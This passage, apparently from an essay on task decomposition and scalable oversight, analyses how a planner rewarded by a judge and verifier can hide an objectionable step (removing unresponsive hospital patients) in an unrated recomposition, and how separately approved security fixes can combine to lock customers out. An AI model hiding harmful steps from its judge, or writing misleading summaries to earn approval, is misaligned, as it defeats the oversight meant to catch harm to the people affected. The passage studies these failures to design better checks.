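The judge rates only the parts and the verifier checks only correctness, so neither checks whether the recomposition is acceptable. A planner can therefore raise its reward by moving an objectionable step from the parts into the recomposition.

In the hospital example, a good judge would object to removing everyone who hadn't answered the letter, since some of them may still need an operation. Now suppose the planner rearranges the work:

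| | Original split | Rearranged split |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask A | Write to all patients | Write to all patients and list those who haven't answered |
| Subtask B | Remove everyone who hasn't answered | Write a program that removes a given name from the waiting list |
| Recomposition | None needed | Run the program on every name in the list |
| Judge's ratings | 1 + 0 | 1 + 1 |
| Verifier: is the list short enough? | 1 | 1 |
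| Reward | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 |

The same patients lose their places in both versions, but the judge approves both rearranged subtasks because every hospital needs to know who hasn't answered and needs a way to take names off its list. Training would favour the rearranged split even if the planner weren't trying to deceive anyone, because it earns more reward. Using the average rating in line 7 doesn't help, since the average rises from 0.5 to 1.

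Mai and colleagues see part of this danger, and they make three proposals for strengthening the generalization from parts to whole.

They would restrict how the planner may combine the parts, for instance to a simple sequence. In the restaurant example, the harmful program had a loop inside another loop, so a ban on nested loops would have excluded it. The ban would allow the rearranged hospital split, which needs only one loop to run the removal program on each name.

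They would also keep the subtasks about as difficult as a person can handle, because very simple subtasks leave more of the thinking to the recomposition. This would help if it made the planner put the decision about whom to remove back into a subtask. But the reward doesn't encourage the planner to do so, and someone would have to measure difficulty and penalise subtasks that are too easy.

Their remaining proposal is to give the judge a summary of the complete solution. A summary such as "patients who did not reply within two weeks lose their places" would expose the problem. But if the planner writes the summary and gets more reward when the judge approves, it could learn to write "the list now contains only patients who confirmed their interest". Someone other than the planner should write the summary, or check it against the solution.

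A more direct remedy is to treat the recomposition as one more subtask and have the judge rate it:

```
reward  =  verifier's score  +  average rating of the parts  +  rating of the recomposition
```

This works as long as the recomposition is simple enough for the judge to understand. If it isn't, the planner has to split the recomposition too, and the same question arises one level up.

Mai and colleagues suggest testing the hypothesis with *sandwiching*, which uses tasks that experts can assess but laypeople can't. Laypeople would give feedback on the parts, and experts would then judge the complete solutions. To catch the hospital problem, the test should record how often experts reject a solution whose parts all had good ratings, and whether these rejections become more frequent as training continues.

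### One task, four splits

Suppose an online shop asks an AI to find the security flaws in its code and fix them. The code has 40 modules and, unknown to anyone, three flaws:

- The login page allows unlimited guesses at a password.
- The emails for resetting a password contain links that never expire.
- The order page shows any order whose number a visitor types in. It relies on the database module to check who is asking, and the database module relies on the order page.

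The split that takes the least work gives each module to one agent, which reads it once. The shop can reuse this split for every later review. The agents find the flaws in the login page and the emails because each is visible within one module. They miss the flaw in the orders because it involves two modules, each of which would be safe if the other did what it relies on.

**For the highest accuracy**, some agent has to look at both modules together, because the third flaw can't be found otherwise. With 40 modules there are 780 possible pairs. If only 90 of them exchange data, reviewing those pairs takes 180 module readings instead of 40. An agent that can take in all the code at once might do better still without any split. For the repairs, accuracy is highest when a final agent merges the fixes and corrects whatever doesn't work. But if it rewrites a fix that an engineer has already approved,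 the shop will run code that the engineer never saw.

**Easiest checking.** Under contract-first decomposition, each repair is tested with an attack that works before the fix and fails after it. This suits all three flaws well once somebody has found them. It doesn't suit the search for flaws, because no test can show that none are left. The coordinator could make each search result easy to verify by splitting the search into known types of flaw, each with its own test. But if the list doesn't include modules that rely on each other's checks, nobody looks for the flaw in the orders. Aksu's rule would keep the search whole and split only the repairs.

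**Best alignment.** Suppose one agent repairs the login page by locking an account after five wrong passwords until the customer sets a new one by email. Another agent fixes the unsafe links by switching off the emails. Each repair stops the attacks it was meant to stop, but together they leave any customer who mistypes a password five times with no way back in. A malicious visitor could also lock out other customers on purpose. This result would get the top score in Mai and colleagues' loop, because the judge would approve each repair and the verifier would find that every attack now fails.

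The shop shouldn't have to say that customers must be able to log in, but current models often miss such unstated requirements. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) tested twelve models on 64 software and research tasks. When the instructions stated every requirement, the eight strongest models completed between 61% and 83% of the tasks at the first attempt. When the models had to infer some requirements from the project, those eight models' success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. Models still did better when they treated the instructions as evidence of what the user wanted than when they followed them literally.

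The agent that switched off the emails might also have asked how locked-out customers would get back in. Tomašev and colleagues use the term *zone of indifference* for the range of instructions that an agent carries out without thinking critically. They want agents to question a request that breaks no rule but is unclear in its context. This agent could have questioned its instruction only if it had known about the lock on the login page.

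| What the shop puts first | Who looks for flaws | Who makes the repairs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One agent per module | The same agents | Nobody finds the flaw in the orders |
| Accuracy | Agents that follow data between modules | Several agents, with one that merges and corrects | The final code differs from the code the engineer approved |
| Ease of checking | One agent per known type of flaw | One agent per flaw, each with a test | Nobody looks for flaws that aren't on the list |
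| Alignment | Any of these | One agent for everything that affects customers' access | Larger repairs that take longer to review |

The sharpest disagreement is over the two repairs to the login system. Keeping them separate makes each one small and easy to test. Giving both to one agent makes the change larger, but lets that agent see how the combined change affects customers.

The shop can split the work differently at each stage. One agent, or a few that follow the data, can search all the code and write a working attack for each flaw, using a copy of the shop to protect customers. The coordinator then groups the repairs by whom they affect, so one agent gets both the lock and the emails, along with the original request and the requirement that customers can always regain access. Another model reorganises each finished repair into named pieces for the engineer who reviews it. Someone then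 installs all the repairs on the copy and tries to use the shop as an ordinary customer, including one who has forgotten the password. If the merging agent changes anything after that, the engineer reviews it again.

This takes more work than reading each module once, and it still can't prove that no flaws remain. The shop also has to make tradeoffs that no test can settle. Locking an account after five wrong passwords protects customers from thieves but annoys those who forget their passwords, and someone at the shop has to decide how much annoyance the protection is worth.
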